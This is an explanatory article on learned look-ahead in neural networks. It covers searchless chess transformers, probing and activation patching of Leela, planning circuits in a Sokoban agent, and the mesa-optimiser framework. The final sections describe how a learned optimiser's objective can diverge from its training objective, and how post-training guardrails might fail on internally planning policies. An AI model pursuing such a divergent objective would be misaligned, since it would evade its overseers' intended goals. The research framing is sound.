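The network is rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training scores, so it would win about 9% of the points in a match between them. On Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The gap may arise because people tend to resign lost positions and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. The two groups' ratings may also not be comparable.

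Larger networks played better, but increasing the size from 136 million to 270 million parameters added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether further scaling would close the gap.

### Errors from seeing only the present position

The network's input describes the current position and almost none of the game's history, so the network can't tell how often a position has already occurred. This matters because a chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that sets a move's predicted chance of winning to 50% if the move would complete a repetition, but the agent still can't plan to avoid being forced into a repetition.

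It also had trouble finishing won games. The training data gives every forced checkmate a score of 100%, whether it takes three moves or five. The agent can therefore start on one winning line, switch to another on its next turn, and keep postponing the win. The early version of LePlanner postponed its arrival for a similar reason.

To correct this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever the network and Stockfish both rated all five above 99%, so the "searchless" agent relied on search in those positions.

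### Later results without search

*CHSM8* (2026) rated the same networks against Stockfish on a different scale. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, scored 2505, lower than the 2584 scored by the one with 136 million. Another model, ChessLFM, improved from 1687 to 2001 with a search to depth 3, which took 30 times as long per move. Even with search, it was weaker than both of these networks were without it, so a good policy alone can play better than a poor one with a shallow search.

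Deep search still adds a great deal to a network's playing strength. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one network was rated 1658 on its own and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move. This gain of 1,593 points is smaller than AlphaGo Zero's in Go. Better policies can also strengthen engines that search. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a 191-million-parameter network distilled from Leela Chess Zero for play without search. Leela engines with Chessformer networks later outperformed fields that included Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

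Puzzle scores are an imperfect guide to playing strength. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), one version of a searchless network improved its puzzle accuracy by 1.05 percentage points, to 94.90%, without playing any better. This matters for studies of look-ahead, which mostly use puzzles.

### Looking ahead inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela's policy network without its usual tree search. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. They count the player's move as the first, the opponent's reply as the second, and the player's follow-up as the third.

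Their main test, *activation patching*, works as follows:

1. Make a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that alters Leela's choice but barely affects the weaker network.
2. Run Leela on both positions.
3. Run it on the original position again, but replace the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the changed position.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct first move falls.

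The effect was unusually large for the square where the third move would land. In layer 10, patching this square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As a control, Jenner and colleagues patched the most influential of the 61 squares not directly involved in each puzzle. This lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

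The second test used a *probe*, a simple model trained to read information from a network's internal numbers. It predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. Together, the two tests support the claims that Leela represents future moves and uses them to choose its move, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves. Both tests followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they don't show that Leela compares alternatives.

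In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found weaker signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela was almost evenly divided between two first moves. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. A network that compares two lines would behave this way, but Cruz can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

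### Solutions that the network computes but doesn't play

A network can represent a winning line and still choose another move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the numbers in each layer of the same Leela network into move probabilities. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer preferred the correct move but the final output didn't. Probes could still read the third move in those puzzles with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved.

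Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the final output usually replaced it with a quiet move. The later layers gave more weight to safety. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity to reduce its emphasis on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random adjustments helped much less.

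Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on these puzzles, and it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits. The policy's mistake is therefore an amortisation gap rather than a fault in the training target, even though an earlier layer had the right answer. They suggest that the preference for safety works well in ordinary games but carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

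### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network for such tasks. It learns by model-free reinforcement learning, without a separate world model or search procedure. Its memory has the same grid layout as the puzzle, and the network runs its three layers three times before each action.

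Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes given the network's memory did far better than control probes given only the puzzle. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

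To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the agent in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. They altered the agent's memory to mark the short route as unused and added a direction at the start of the long route, leaving the agent to work out the rest. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these changes, and how often it did so after control changes of similar size from untrained probes.

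| Layer altered | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. Changing a box's planned direction changed what the agent did in 49.3% of cases. Counting a success whenever any of the three alternative directions worked raised the figure to 82.5%. Changing the agent's own planned direction had less effect, with only 7.1% and 20.7% on the same two measures. The agent therefore seems to plan mainly in terms of where the boxes will go.

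Extra computation improves these plans. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the routes they read from its memory matched its later moves more closely. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six waiting steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, mostly by preventing early pushes that made a level unsolvable. Waiting more than 16 steps reduced the benefit slightly.

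The agent had also learned to give itself more time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Making it wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. Its plans were also less accurate when a circle began than at comparable moments without one. In effect, the network had learned to delay action when its plan was poor.

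### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the mechanism in the network's weights. Certain parts of the memory, which they call path channels, store planned movements in particular directions. The network starts routes from both the boxes and the targets and extends them square by square until they meet. Obstacles add negative values that spread back along a route and erase dead ends. When two routes conflict, the one with the stronger values suppresses the other.

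Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing what the other 37 channels had stored lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. This is strong evidence that the network uses its plans. The competition between routes also resembles a search.

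The mechanism also works on some levels larger than the 10-by-10-square ones used in training. In the 2024 study, a version with a new output stage solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. It solved zigzag corridors up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, however long it waited. In the 2025 study, strengthening the weights that extend routes let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level.

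All these levels have the same kind of goal, even though the targets are in different places. An explicit planner can also handle a change to the goal, such as a new penalty for pushing a box across a certain square, and search as before. None of these studies tested the Sokoban network with such a change. Its mechanism starts from boxes and targets, so it has no obvious way to account for the penalty without more training. The experiments on Leela didn't change the goal of chess either. There is therefore still no evidence of a general search that works for new goals, and a guardrail added after training could still have no effect on a policy that plans internally.

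### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimiser because it searches for good network weights. If the resulting network is also an optimiser, the paper calls it a *mesa-optimiser*. A mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the training objective. For example, an agent trained to reach doors that are always red might learn to seek red objects, and later ignore a blue door.

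The definition concerns what happens inside a system, not how well it performs. A bottle cap doesn't meet it, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Likewise, chess results alone can't show that Ruoss and colleagues' network meets the definition. Hubinger and colleagues did think, however, that a network trained by reinforcement learning to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search.

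They use a simple model to explain why training might produce such networks. Suppose an environment has N situations that each need a different policy. Training has a total effort P, and it costs f(x) of this effort to produce a network that can do an amount x of searching when it acts. The remaining training effort is divided among the situations, so the total optimisation for each one is

(P − f(x))/N + x

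Hubinger and colleagues model training as having a fixed amount of optimization power, P, to use across N types of environment. Training a network to do an amount x of optimization itself uses f(x) of that power, and the rest is divided among the environment types. If f(x) = x² and P = 100, the best x is 1 when N is 2, and 5 when N is 10, so more varied environments favour networks that search. Hubinger and colleagues also expect memory to favour these networks and penalties on computing time to discourage them. DRC has recurrent memory, which fits the prediction about memory, but Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without it.

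Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) conclude that DRC is a mesa-optimiser. It develops competing routes and selects among them, but it is less clear whether it has an explicit objective. The 2024 study did not find a value for each plan, and its low-confidence conclusion was that the network doesn't search by comparing such values. In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels act as a value function, with positive values spreading from targets and negative ones from obstacles.

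These values don't include the training penalty of 0.1 per step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of that route meet first, not because the route has a better score. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The learned value therefore differs from the reward, but the agent still tries to put boxes on targets. The evidence for Leela is weaker still, because the look-ahead experiments did not identify an objective that the network uses to compare lines of play.
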